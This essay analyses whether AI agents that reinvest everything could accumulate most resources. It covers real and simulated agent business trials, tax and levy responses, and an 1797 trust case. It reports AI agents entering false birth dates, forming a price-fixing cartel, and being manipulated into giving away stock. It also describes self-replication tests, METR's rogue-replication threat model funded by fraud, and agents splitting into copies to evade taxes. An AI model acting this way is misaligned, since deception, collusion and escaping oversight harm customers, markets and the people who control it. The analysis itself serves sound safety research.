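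This gives the population argument less support than it seems to, because Hanson and colleagues assume the most important part, that quiet civilisations don't block loud ones. They reason that, without wide coordination, local obstacles rarely stop a process from spreading over very large areas. This is plausible for civilisations millions of light-years apart that don't know about each other, but less so for a hundred agents in one economy, who trade with the expansionist and can see it growing from the start.

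The model also has no single winner. Loud civilisations start far apart and travel at the same speed, so none can surround another. The earliest tend to get the largest regions, and later ones fill the gaps. Hanson and colleagues usually assume that civilisations stop expanding where they meet, but don't claim to know whether the neighbours would fight. For AI agents, the closest parallel is the earlier case of several expansionists with equal growth rates.

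The evidence for loud civilisations is indirect. The paper's main argument is that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. If loud civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that finds itself in empty space must have appeared before they do. To explain why we see none of them, the paper infers that they expand at more than half the speed of light. Most of those close enough for us to see would then already have reached us and prevented us from appearing. Carlsmith finds it simpler to suppose that life is extremely rare and nobody else is out there. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the absence of loud civilisations doesn't rule out machines that spread without being visible.

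The deadline matters for bounded agents too, because loud civilisations prevent new ones like ours from arising in the regions they control. An expansionist agent on Earth could leave every existing satiated agent's stock alone and claim everything else. A warehouse agent created afterwards would need only a modest stock, but would have to rent or buy it from the expansionist or from an older agent willing to sell.

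## What AI agents can now earn, keep and reinvest

The returns of 5 or 10 per cent in the examples so far are assumptions. Since 2025 a few companies have given AI agents real money to run businesses, and most of the published results are losses.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, published the results of the newest trial on 5 December 2026. The company let three models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email. The agents came up with the business ideas themselves, including same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders.

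After 77 hours all fifteen businesses had lost money. The losses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to $2,742, or 18 per cent of the starting capital. Spending in this table is the loss plus the revenue:

| Model | Sales | Total revenue | Average spending per business | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 |
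| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing little business. It spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Claude's funeral business had the highest revenue of the fifteen, $338, but also the largest loss, $503.

Claude was closer to breaking even than these losses suggest. Only 1.7 per cent of the clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by humans. At 4 per cent, with the same spending and average sale, its five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and lost about $14 each. But none of these figures includes the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish. The trial was also very short, lasting three days in the holiday season. Faisal says the rules allowed no human help, but he counts 21 requests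 for it from Astra alone.

### A shop, a café and some vending machines

Andon Labs has also run a shop in San Francisco since April 2026. Luna, an agent based on Claude, got $100,000 and an instruction to turn it into a profitable business. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicts a profit within three months, but the founders call that unlikely. The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks.

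Later reports differ on the size of the loss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* puts it at $62,000 after four months. An SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that $60,000 of the $100,000 was left in September, a loss of $40,000, and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The two figures may count different costs. Rent is $7,500 a month, or about $41,000 from April to mid-September, so with sales that low, a $40,000 loss can't include all of the rent, wages and AI costs. Presumably Andon Labs pays some of the bills separately.

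It is also unclear how much of the work Luna does. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's own blog, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to consult a board when a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain. SFGate's reporter found that humans still had to approve Luna's decisions. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself and the AI had a checklist.

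Andon Labs' café in Stockholm lost $6,000 under Google's Gemini, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, and the company then switched to an OpenAI model. The café still wasn't profitable in November 2026. In the summer, the agent in charge, Mona, noticed that unsold pastries were going to waste and stopped ordering fresh food altogether, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). Lunchtime customers now walk in, find the display empty and leave. Staff have caught other mistakes, such as an order of 120 eggs for a café without a stove (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

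Vending machines have gone better, probably because they are simpler to run. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's office that a version of Claude ran in partnership with Andon Labs. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools and made it check prices and delivery times before making an offer. By December 2025 the shop rarely had a losing week, though Anthropic gives no total profit in dollars.

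People still checked every purchase the agent made, delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Staff also stopped it from signing a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which would have broken a 1958 US law. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, the reporters talked it into giving away its whole inventory.

In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, claimed that humans probably couldn't do much better than the vending agent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him but gives no financial accounts to check the claim against, and Petersson has a stake in it. The sums are small in any case. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 for seven machines, or about $2,000 each, before costs.

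### Simulated profits

Agents do much better in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, also built by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000. In August Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182 in a version where three models competed, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

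The balance grew sixteenfold in a year mainly because the starting sum was tiny. One machine can sell only a limited number of drinks. If Opus 4.6 made the same $7,500 every year, its balance would not quite double in the second year and would grow by only 11 per cent in the tenth. To keep compounding, the agent would have to find more locations that earned as much as the first.

Some of the behaviour in these simulations would also be risky in a real market. Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel when it competed with other agents. In the August test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

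### Turning a profit into a growth rate

Suppose an agent could make the simulated $7,500 a year with a real machine. To get a growth rate, we need some further assumptions, and the numbers here are guesses:

- The machine costs $5,000, so with $500 in cash the agent starts with $5,500.
- The machine loses $500 of its value each year.
- A human charges $3,000 a year to restock it.
- Running the model costs $2,000 a year.
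- The agent reinvests everything that is left, and every further machine earns as much as the first.

That leaves $2,000 a year, a return of 36 per cent, or about 31 per cent compounded continuously. If nobody else grew, an agent starting with $5,500 and growing at that rate would match the world's roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in about 81 years. There aren't enough good places for vending machines, so it would have to move into other businesses long before then.

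The result depends heavily on the cost of running the model. At $4,000 a year instead of $2,000, the growth rate is zero, and at $5,000 the agent loses 18 per cent of its capital in the first year. Cheaper computing could therefore make a shrinking business grow even if the agent became no better at selling.

### Can agents run copies of themselves?

An agent that earns more than it costs to run could also expand by starting copies of itself. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for this. They cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model out of its developer's systems, starting the copy elsewhere and keeping it running.

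Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9 groups. Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that success rates on its replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

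These are success rates on separate tasks in controlled environments. If replication took four independent steps and an agent had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time without retries. The models in RepliBench had particular trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The Institute thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it hadn't seen models make one spontaneously. But these results all predate the models in the December 2026 business trial, which may well do better.

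Passing an identity check can also depend on a willingness to lie. In the business trial, Gemini twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude refused to do so. Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. An agent with fewer scruples might get further than we'd expect from its skill at other tasks.

The replication tests also don't measure whether a copy can earn enough to cover its running costs. Copying software costs almost nothing, but each running copy needs hardware and electricity, so fifteen copies of an AI shopkeeper that loses money would lose fifteen times as much.

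### METR's early forecast

In November 2024, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found no decisive barrier to unauthorised agents growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. Its paper, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, assumed that the agents could earn money through cybercrime and then buy or steal the chips they needed. Email fraud against companies alone might bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

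The number of agents such an income would support depends on the cost of running each one. Suppose the agents earn $200 million a year and each needs one chip, which rents for $2 an hour (these numbers are illustrative, not METR's). Each agent would then cost about $17,500 a year, so the income would support roughly 11,400 agents. If one chip could run ten agents, the same income would support about 114,000.

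This gives a ceiling on the population but no lasting growth rate. Email fraud is a limited market, and once the agents had taken their share, another thousand copies would add costs without necessarily adding income. To grow further, they would need new sources of money and somebody to keep supplying them with chips, which might get harder as the population became more conspicuous.

Evidence since 2024 supports METR's assumptions about replication better than those about income. Models have become much better at the individual tasks involved in replication, but the agents in the December 2026 trial couldn't cover their costs from legal sales, even though they didn't pay for computing. The trial doesn't show how much agents could earn from fraud, because Andon Labs required easy refunds and banned unsolicited sales messages, and a criminal agent would ignore both rules.

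### Whose money is it?

An agent can control money without owning it. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna claimed to "own and operate" the San Francisco shop. But Andon Labs put up the $100,000 and legally employs the staff, and NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* quotes Petersson as saying that the founders had to sign the lease. The money left in the account presumably belongs to the company too. Luna also applied for credit, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. If a bank had agreed, Andon Labs would presumably have owed the debt.

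No agent in these trials pays for its own computing out of its earnings. The December accounts leave out the cost of computing, and Luna's sales don't cover it. These agents keep running because their owners are willing to subsidise them.

### Growth that nobody asked for

Owners also made most of the decisions to expand. Anthropic extended the vending business to New York and London because employees there wanted machines, although the agent couldn't yet reliably make a profit on popular items. At LenDb, a database of mortgage loan officers, an AI chief executive called Andrew sets daily priorities and writes the code, but a human board sets the direction and approves anything that commits the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LenDb.ai Launches a Free Loan Officer Database* (November 2026), a largely promotional piece. Any growth will therefore be mostly the owners' decision.

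Agents have some choice in how hard they pursue the growth their owners ask for. The December trial comes closest to measuring this. With the same $1,000 and the same instruction to make a profit, Astra spent an average of $89 per business and Claude spent $342. But they had no profits to reinvest, so they were spending their starting capital, and 77 hours is too short for an agent to gain much by accumulating money first. A model that spends freely on advertising for three days might still hand over all its profits at the end of the year.

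An agent's statements about growth are also weak evidence. In Project Vend, a second agent acted as chief executive and ended one message to the shopkeeper with "Build the empire." It approved requests to give customers lenient financial treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of this agent.

The return on a second or tenth business is also unknown, because none of these agents has used its own profits to build a chain of businesses. The largest gap in the evidence concerns the reinvestment rate, since no published trial seems to have tested whether an agent keeps reinvesting over a long period without being told to.

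Such a trial wouldn't be hard to design. An experimenter could give an agent a limited job and far more money than the job requires, with no instructions about the surplus, then leave it alone for a year. A bounded agent would leave the surplus unspent or return it, while an expansionist one would invest it and reinvest the proceeds. The experimenter could also replace the model halfway through to see whether its successor kept reinvesting.

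The San Francisco shop comes close to this in length. Its founders plan to keep it open for the full three-year lease and to move Luna to better models as they come out. But they told Luna to make a profit, so even if the shop opens ten branches, we won't know whether Luna would have expanded without that instruction.

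## What it would take to stop the growth

An expansionist agent's share rises only while it grows faster than everyone else. The other agents, their owners or a government can close the gap in growth rates by slowing the expansionist or helping the others grow faster. How much they have to do, and how soon, depends on the size of the gap.

### How large a response

Suppose an expansionist agent holds 1 per cent of all resources and grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the population. It would hold half of all resources in 92 years. An annual levy of 5 per cent of its holdings would close the gap and keep its share at 1 per cent. Anything else that lowers its growth by 5 points a year would work equally well. A ban that keeps it out of its best markets or a fine that takes half its holdings every 14 years could do this.

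A single fine has a much weaker effect. If a court takes half the agent's holdings once, the agent regains its former share in 14 years. If the court takes nine-tenths, recovery takes 46 years, and the share then keeps growing as before.

A levy smaller than the gap only delays the agent if the government spends the money. If the government invests the money on behalf of everyone else, their holdings grow as well, and the expansionist's share can't rise above

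1 − levy / gap.

The same formula applied earlier to an expansionist whose successors stop reinvesting.

| Levy on the expansionist's holdings | Time to half if the government spends the revenue | Highest share if it invests the revenue for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 years | 100% |
| 1% a year | 115 years | 80% |
| 2.5% a year | 184 years | 50% |
| 4% a year | 460 years | 20% |
| 5% a year | Never | Stays at about 1%, then slowly falls |

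Half the gap is therefore enough to keep the expansionist from ever gaining a majority, provided somebody saves the proceeds. Satiated agents wouldn't save them, so a public fund would probably have to.

The levy also has to take a larger share of the expansionist's income than of the others'. Suppose all agents earn 10 per cent, the expansionist reinvests everything and the rest reinvest half. A tax that takes half of everybody's income cuts the expansionist's growth from 10 per cent to 5 and the others' from 5 to 2.5. The gap shrinks to 2.5 points, which doubles the wait to 184 years. A tax at the same rate for everyone would close the gap only if it took all income.

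### How soon

| Change in share | 5-point gap | Odds double every year | Odds double every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 48 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 months |
| From 10% to 25% | 22 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 months |
| From 25% to half | 22 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 months |

Suppose the other agents take a year to notice the problem, two years to agree on a levy and one more to start collecting it. Over those four years, a 5-point gap raises the expansionist's share from 1 per cent to only 1.2 per cent. If its odds double every year, its share reaches 14 per cent, which still leaves the others with most of the resources. If its odds double every month, its share passes half in the seventh month, before the others have noticed the problem.

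Noticing the growth could easily take longer than a year. A share of 1.2 per cent doesn't look like a threat, and most businesses that grow fast for a few years then slow down. Even with daily counts, estimates of the Delta variant's advantage stabilised only after it had reached 15 per cent of cases. An agent's accounts would show its growth more directly, if somebody read them. But if an agent's odds double monthly and it publishes accounts once a year, its odds rise about 4,000-fold between reports.

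A late response can still work. A levy of 10 points against a growth gap of 5 points brings the odds down as fast as they rose, as long as the expansionist can't avoid paying. When growth is very fast, though, the rule has to exist beforehand. A tax that applies automatically to any agent above a certain size can take effect without debate.

### Copying the expansionist

The majority could also leave the expansionist alone and match its growth. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument takes its name from a proof about certain two-player games in which both sides have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have one.

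The version about resources is less rigorous. If a minority with 1 per cent of the resources has found a good way to gain influence, the other 99 per cent can be divided into 99 equal groups that each do the same thing. All hundred groups are then in the same position, so each should expect to end up with a hundredth. The majority keeps 99 per cent on average, without having to know in advance which strategy is best.

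One copier would be enough to stop the expansionist from gaining a majority, because the two would stay equal in size. If nine of the other ninety-nine agents in the opening example matched its growth, its share could never exceed 10 per cent. But the nine copiers would end up with nearly all of the other 90 per cent, so the ninety agents that didn't copy would lose their share anyway. They would be better off only if the nine had agreed to use their gains for everybody's benefit, or had goals the ninety didn't mind.

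Bounded agents may not copy at all, because satiated ones have no use for the proceeds and impatient ones would have to give up the spending they care about most.

A fixed need is less of an obstacle than it looks. Suppose the archive agent has $1 million, earns 10 per cent on it, spends $80,000 a year on upkeep and reinvests the rest. After t years it has

$800,000 + $200,000 × e^(0.1t).

Suppose a bounded agent spends a fixed amount on upkeep, equal to four-fifths of its starting income, and reinvests the rest. It grows at only 2 per cent a year at first, but its growth rate approaches 10 per cent as its income outgrows its upkeep. It ends up with a fifth as much as an expansionist that started with the same amount and spent nothing. If all ninety-nine bounded agents did this, the expansionist's share would level off at just under 5 per cent. If an agent instead kept spending four-fifths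 of its income as that income grew, its wealth would keep shrinking relative to the expansionist's.

Copying is also harder for agents that can't coordinate. If the majority consists of thousands of tiny agents, they have to pool their money before they can do what an agent with 1 per cent can do. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could help human investors with the same problem by letting banks invest deposits more freely, and by making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public, or harder for them to stay private. These measures would narrow the gap in returns but wouldn't make anyone save more.

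How long the others keep their majority also depends on how much risk they accept. Suppose the expansionist stakes a fifth of its wealth each round on the earlier bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning. If the others start with 99 per cent of all resources and refuse to bet, they typically lose their majority after about 230 rounds. If they stake a tenth of their wealth each round, they grow three-quarters as fast as the expansionist and keep their majority for about 900 rounds. A fairly cautious agent can therefore get most of the growth, but one whose purpose would fail if it lost its stock may not be willing to bet at all.

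Some strategies can't be copied usefully. If the expansionist grows by fraud or sabotage, ninety-nine agents that do the same will mostly harm each other. Carlsmith's locusts would burn nearly everything they take, so agents that want to use their resources for something else can't fully imitate them.

### Who would bother to stop it

Christiano also points out that a majority doesn't have to compete on equal terms, since it can prevent the minority from growing or tax its gains. But perhaps no bounded agent has enough reason to do either.

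Suppose each of the ninety-nine satiated agents has $1 million and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the expansionist, if nobody stops it, will take everything in 50 years. Stopping it now would cost $1 million in total. The expected loss is $100,000 per agent, but it lies far in the future, so its present value depends on how patient the agents are:

| Discount rate | Present value to one agent | Present value to all ninety-nine |
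|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | $37,000 | $3.6 million |
| 10% a year | $670 | $67,000 |

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, stopping the expansionist isn't worth the cost even if everyone contributes. At 2 per cent, it is clearly worth it to the group, but no agent would pay the $1 million alone. If all ninety-nine share the cost, each pays about $10,000 to avoid a loss worth $37,000, but each would do better still by letting the other ninety-eight pay.

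The agents don't all need to agree, because a coalition of 28 would make a small net gain even if the other 71 contributed nothing. But each of the 28 would rather be among those contributing nothing. A boycott has the same weakness, because an agent that stops buying the expansionist's services loses a cheap supplier while its neighbours keep theirs.

Stopping the growth also takes the least effort early on, when it seems least urgent. When the expansionist holds 1 per cent of the world's resources, an annual levy of 5 per cent on its holdings takes 0.05 per cent of the world's resources from a weak opponent. Once it holds 40 per cent, the same levy has to take 2 per cent from an opponent two-thirds as rich as everyone else combined.

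In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi examines this difficulty on the scale of civilisations. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over it. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed, but no group could have stopped the change because global coordination was impossible at the time.

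Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop such pressure. These are a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let each party ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, it is at least as likely as all three failing. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of arising if the earlier ones don't. The probability that all three fail is then 12.5 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, not estimates that Assadi defends. He argues that nobody can confidently rule out such a future without being very confident that at least one condition will hold.

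These conditions are much easier to meet for a hundred agents in one economy than for the whole world. The agents may already live under a government that collects taxes and enforces contracts, and taxing one more rich agent would take little extra work. The government's officials also have their own reasons to act, regardless of how the warehouse agent views the next fifty years. Assadi notes that modern societies often accept a competitive disadvantage, and he cites the many countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. But he warns that the weak competition of recent centuries may not last.

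### Taxes and spending rules

Not every tax would work. Trammell and Patel consider a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid back to everyone equally. This tax doesn't discourage saving in an economy where output is proportional to capital, because it falls equally on spending now and later. But it doesn't narrow the growth gap either. Suppose an impatient agent with $1 million earns 10 per cent a year and spends $80,000. With a 50 per cent tax on purchases, the $80,000 buys about $53,000 of goods and the rest goes to the government. The agent's wealth still grows at 2 per cent, while an expansionist that consumes nothing pays no tax and grows at 10 per cent.

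The equal payments help agents with little wealth, but they come out of consumption, which is a shrinking share of an economy whose main owners hardly consume. Trammell and Patel conclude that a flat tax still eventually leads to complete concentration of capital. They think preventing that requires a lifetime tax bill that takes a larger fraction of large fortunes than of small ones.

A progressive tax on capital can stop the growth. Suppose a government taxes only the part of an agent's holdings above a tenth of the world total, at 10 per cent a year. An expansionist with a 20 per cent share pays the tax on half of its holdings, so it loses 5 per cent of them each year. That cancels a 5-point advantage in annual growth, and its share stops rising. At a rate of 6 per cent, its share would stop rising at 60 per cent, and at 5 per cent it would never stop. The top rate therefore has to exceed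 the growth gap by a good margin to keep the share small.

Software could get around a tax threshold more easily than a person. An expansionist with half the world's resources could divide itself into ten copies that each own 5 per cent, and none of them would owe anything. To prevent this, the tax office would have to treat agents with the same goals, or the same controller, as one taxpayer. That may be hard to prove if the copies trade under different names.

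A tax meant to stop a pure expansionist's growth has to fall on capital or income, because the expansionist never consumes what it invests. Trammell and Patel think a progressive tax on consumption would work about as well as one on capital, but their reason is that people eventually consume whatever they invest. They also favour heavy taxes on large inheritances, since people care less about their heirs' money than about their own and would keep saving, but an agent that never dies leaves no inheritance to tax.

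In a fully automated economy, growth comes from saving, so a capital tax that discourages saving lowers the growth rate for everybody. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth in order to limit inequality. Bounded agents should mind it less than most, because many of them have little use for growth.

Their other proposal is to extend to individuals the minimum spending rule that already applies to foundations. If the government confiscates whatever an owner was required to spend but didn't, the rule works like a 100 per cent tax on saving above a certain level. At a 10 per cent return, a population that reinvests half its income spends 5 per cent of its wealth a year, so a 5 per cent minimum would keep an expansionist from growing faster than the population. But if the return rises to 100 per cent, the population spends 50 per cent of its wealth, and an expansionist that spends only the minimum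 grows 45 percentage points faster each year. The minimum should therefore be a fraction of income instead of wealth.

Some owners, they note, might "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. Almost anything an AI agent spends money on is close to investment. When it rents more computers to run itself, it could be consuming or expanding, and its accounts might look the same either way.

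### Capital that moves away

A government can't tax the expansionist much more than the expansionist would lose by leaving. If the expansionist can move its hardware to a country without the tax and earn 2 points less there, the tax can reduce a 5-point gap by only about 2 points. The expansionist then reaches half in 153 years instead of 92.

Trammell and Patel expect capital to become easier to move between countries. Owners rarely ship machines abroad, but they can put all their new investment elsewhere and let the old machines wear out. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has equal capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The other country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised its tax after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or in less than a year at 100 per cent. Robot factories also wouldn't need a skilled local workforce, and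 some might operate in international waters or in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

American trust law provides a real example. In a trust, one person manages property for another, and most states used to limit how long a family trust could last. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, reports that twenty states had abolished the main limit to attract business. He and Max Schanzenbach estimate that about $100 billion had moved to these states by 2003, roughly a tenth of all the trust assets that institutions reported. Only the states that also did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere gained assets. In this case the owners were mostly avoiding federal tax on transfers between generations, and they could move a trust just by appointing a trustee in another state.

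Governments can push back. Trammell and Patel recount that in 2010 the United States threatened a 30 per cent tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland needed the American economy far more than the United States needed Switzerland's. But if capital can grow without workers, a tax haven could eventually outgrow the countries trying to punish it, by the process Davidson describes for a leading country. Trammell and Patel find some hope in AI systems that could monitor tax agreements and make threats credible.

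Land can't move, so a government can tax it without driving it away. But Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of income at no more than about 5 per cent, and a tax can't take more than the resources earn. At a 10 per cent return, such a tax would slow growth by at most about half a percentage point a year, a tenth of a 5-point gap.

### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson was one of the richest merchant bankers in England when he died in 1797. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010), he left modest sums to his wife and children and put the remaining £600,000 or so into a trust. The trustees had to reinvest all its income in land until his sons, and any grandsons born or conceived before his death, had all died. The eldest male descendant of each of his three sons would then receive a third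 of the fund. Nobody alive at his death could receive any of it. The trust was therefore a nearly pure expansionist, with a reinvestment rate of 100 per cent and a time limit.

The public was alarmed. The court report gave £19 million as the lowest estimate of the fund's eventual value, assuming a 5 per cent return for 70 years. That figure is correct if the trustees add interest twice a year. Another estimate, which Sitkoff cites, was £38.4 million, exactly six doublings of £600,000.

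Thellusson's family went to court nine months after his death to overturn the will. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, disliked the will but found it valid in April 1799, saying he couldn't invent a new rule as a judge. Within months he took a bill to Parliament. Its supporters wanted to prevent "posthumous avarice", and one of them warned that so much property in one person's hands would endanger the state. The bill passed by 50 votes to 3 and became law in July 1800.

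The Accumulations Act let people order income to build up only for the giver's lifetime, for 21 years after the giver's death, or during the childhood of certain beneficiaries. The Act did not affect Thellusson's own trust, because it applied to existing wills only if the person who made them was still alive and sane a year after it passed.

In spite of this, the fund hardly grew. The last of the nine relatives died in 1856, and in 1859 the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds, slightly less than at the start. Lawyers usually get the blame, and the case did produce more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000. But the figures the Scottish Law Commission collects suggest that litigation explains only part of the shortfall:

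| Assumption | Value of the fund |
|---|---|
| 5% for 70 years, as projected | £19.0 million |
| 5% for the 59 years the trust lasted | £11.1 million |
| 3.3% for 59 years | £4.2 million |
| Actual value in 1859 | Just over £0.5 million |

The 3.3 per cent figure comes from an 1831 speech by Brougham, a later Lord Chancellor, who said the estate had brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died. If he was right, the projections assumed far too high a return. At 3.3 per cent, spending £150,000 evenly over the life of the trust would have reduced its final value by roughly £0.5 million. Even if the trustees had spent it all on the first day, the reduction would have been about £1.1 million, which leaves more than £2.5 million unexplained.

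Sitkoff mentions other causes that affect trusts like this one, including trustees' fees, continual court supervision and rules that steered trustees into low-return investments. The sources don't show how much each of them reduced Thellusson's fund. Losses and poor returns, not the new law, removed all 5 points of growth that had frightened Parliament. Benjamin Franklin's two charitable funds of £1,000 each, which he left to accumulate from 1790, also did poorly, although charities are exempt from the limits on accumulation.

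If the law had applied, 21 years of reinvestment at 5 per cent would have turned £600,000 into £1.7 million, compared with £11.1 million after 59 years. A time limit like this works against slow growth. An expansionist agent with a 1 per cent share and a 5-point gap would reach only about 2.8 per cent in 21 years, but if its odds doubled every year, it would pass half in the seventh year. The Act also allowed accumulation throughout the giver's life, so a similar rule would let software that never dies accumulate forever.

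Sitkoff doubts that such laws are necessary. He argues that an accumulating fund can gain a disproportionate share of wealth only if it earns more than all other investments, which trustees can't reliably do. This is true if the other owners also reinvest everything. If they spend half their income, a fund with average returns outgrows them, provided its costs are low. English law has since moved toward his view. The Law Commission recommended repealing the rule in 1998, and the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* put its recommendations into effect with minor changes.

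Parliament responded within three years of Thellusson's death, before the fund had grown noticeably. With a 5-point gap, an agent's share would have risen from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent in that time. If its odds doubled every month, it would have had a majority before the family went to court. Publicity also helped speed the response, because Thellusson's widow and children broke with custom and announced what the estate contained. An agent that spreads its holdings over many accounts might go unnoticed until much later.

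Thellusson's relatives were the most persistent opponents of his trust. They fought it for decades and would have shared the money if they had won. Bounded agents have no such financial incentive, unless a government offers them a share of what it takes from the expansionist. Thellusson's trustees also had to obey the court. An agent with the same instructions could hire its own lawyers, lobby against a levy and start moving its assets abroad the day someone proposed it.

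## What a majority share does and does not give

An expansionist agent can own most of the world without making anyone else poorer. Suppose the archive agent has $1 million in an economy worth $100 million, a share of 1 per cent. The economy then grows to $1 trillion, and the expansionist gets all of the growth. The archive agent's share falls to one in a million, but it still has its $1 million and the archive is intact. It suffers an absolute loss only if its money buys less, or if somebody changes the rules it depends on or takes what it has.

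### Relative and absolute loss

Christiano thinks a falling share matters even to people who are getting richer. He expects AI systems, like some human employees, to accumulate wealth partly because their employers can't monitor them perfectly. Humans gain from the work too, so they end up richer in absolute terms unless there is a conflict or a race for scarce resources. He compares this to China's rise, which makes Americans better off unless there is conflict. But people also care about their share of influence over the future, which shrinks as AI systems get richer.

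An agent's share of total wealth may matter because some things have a fixed total. A country has one set of laws, and there are only so many galaxies within reach, so anyone who wants a say over these gets less with a smaller share. The warehouse agent doesn't need galaxies, so it loses nothing if its share of them shrinks, although its human owner might. The opposing view is that only absolute wealth counts, since someone with a millionth of a rich country's wealth may live much better than someone with a hundredth of a poor village's.

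Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes two kinds of power. Power-to is the ability to get things done, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich while patients get healthier. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, so one party can have it only if another is subject to it. Resources mainly provide power-to, so we can't infer from an agent's wealth alone that it controls anyone.

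Bales also describes a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. He considers this a kind of disempowerment, because humans have no say in the broad course of civilisation, but he accepts that others might disagree.

### Being outbid

A falling share does become an absolute loss when agents have to keep buying something in fixed supply. Suppose a region has 100 plots of land, and 100 agents with equal incomes each spend a tenth of their income on rent. Each agent gets one plot. Now the expansionist's income grows until it is 99 times the combined income of all the others. If everyone still spends a tenth on rent, rents rise 99-fold, so the expansionist gets 99 plots and the others, whose incomes haven't changed, share one.

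The same can happen with energy. Suppose the archive agent has a fixed income of $80,000 a year. It spends $20,000 on repairs and needs 400 megawatt-hours of electricity, which cost $100 each at first. Demand from the expansionist then raises the price by 5 per cent a year:

| Year | Price per megawatt-hour | Cost of 400 megawatt-hours | Part of its needs the agent can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $40,000 | All, with $20,000 to spare |
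| 8 | $149 | $59,700 | All, with almost nothing to spare |
| 20 | $272 | $108,700 | 55% |
| 50 | $1,218 | $487,300 | 12% |

The agent would be safe if it owned solar panels that covered its needs, because a higher price would only make the panels more valuable. A satiated agent should therefore prefer to own the things it uses rather than the money to buy them. Even then, a tax could force it to sell. A 1 per cent annual tax on a $100,000 plot is $1,000, but if the plot's value rises 99-fold, the tax rises to $99,000, which is more than the archive agent's whole income.

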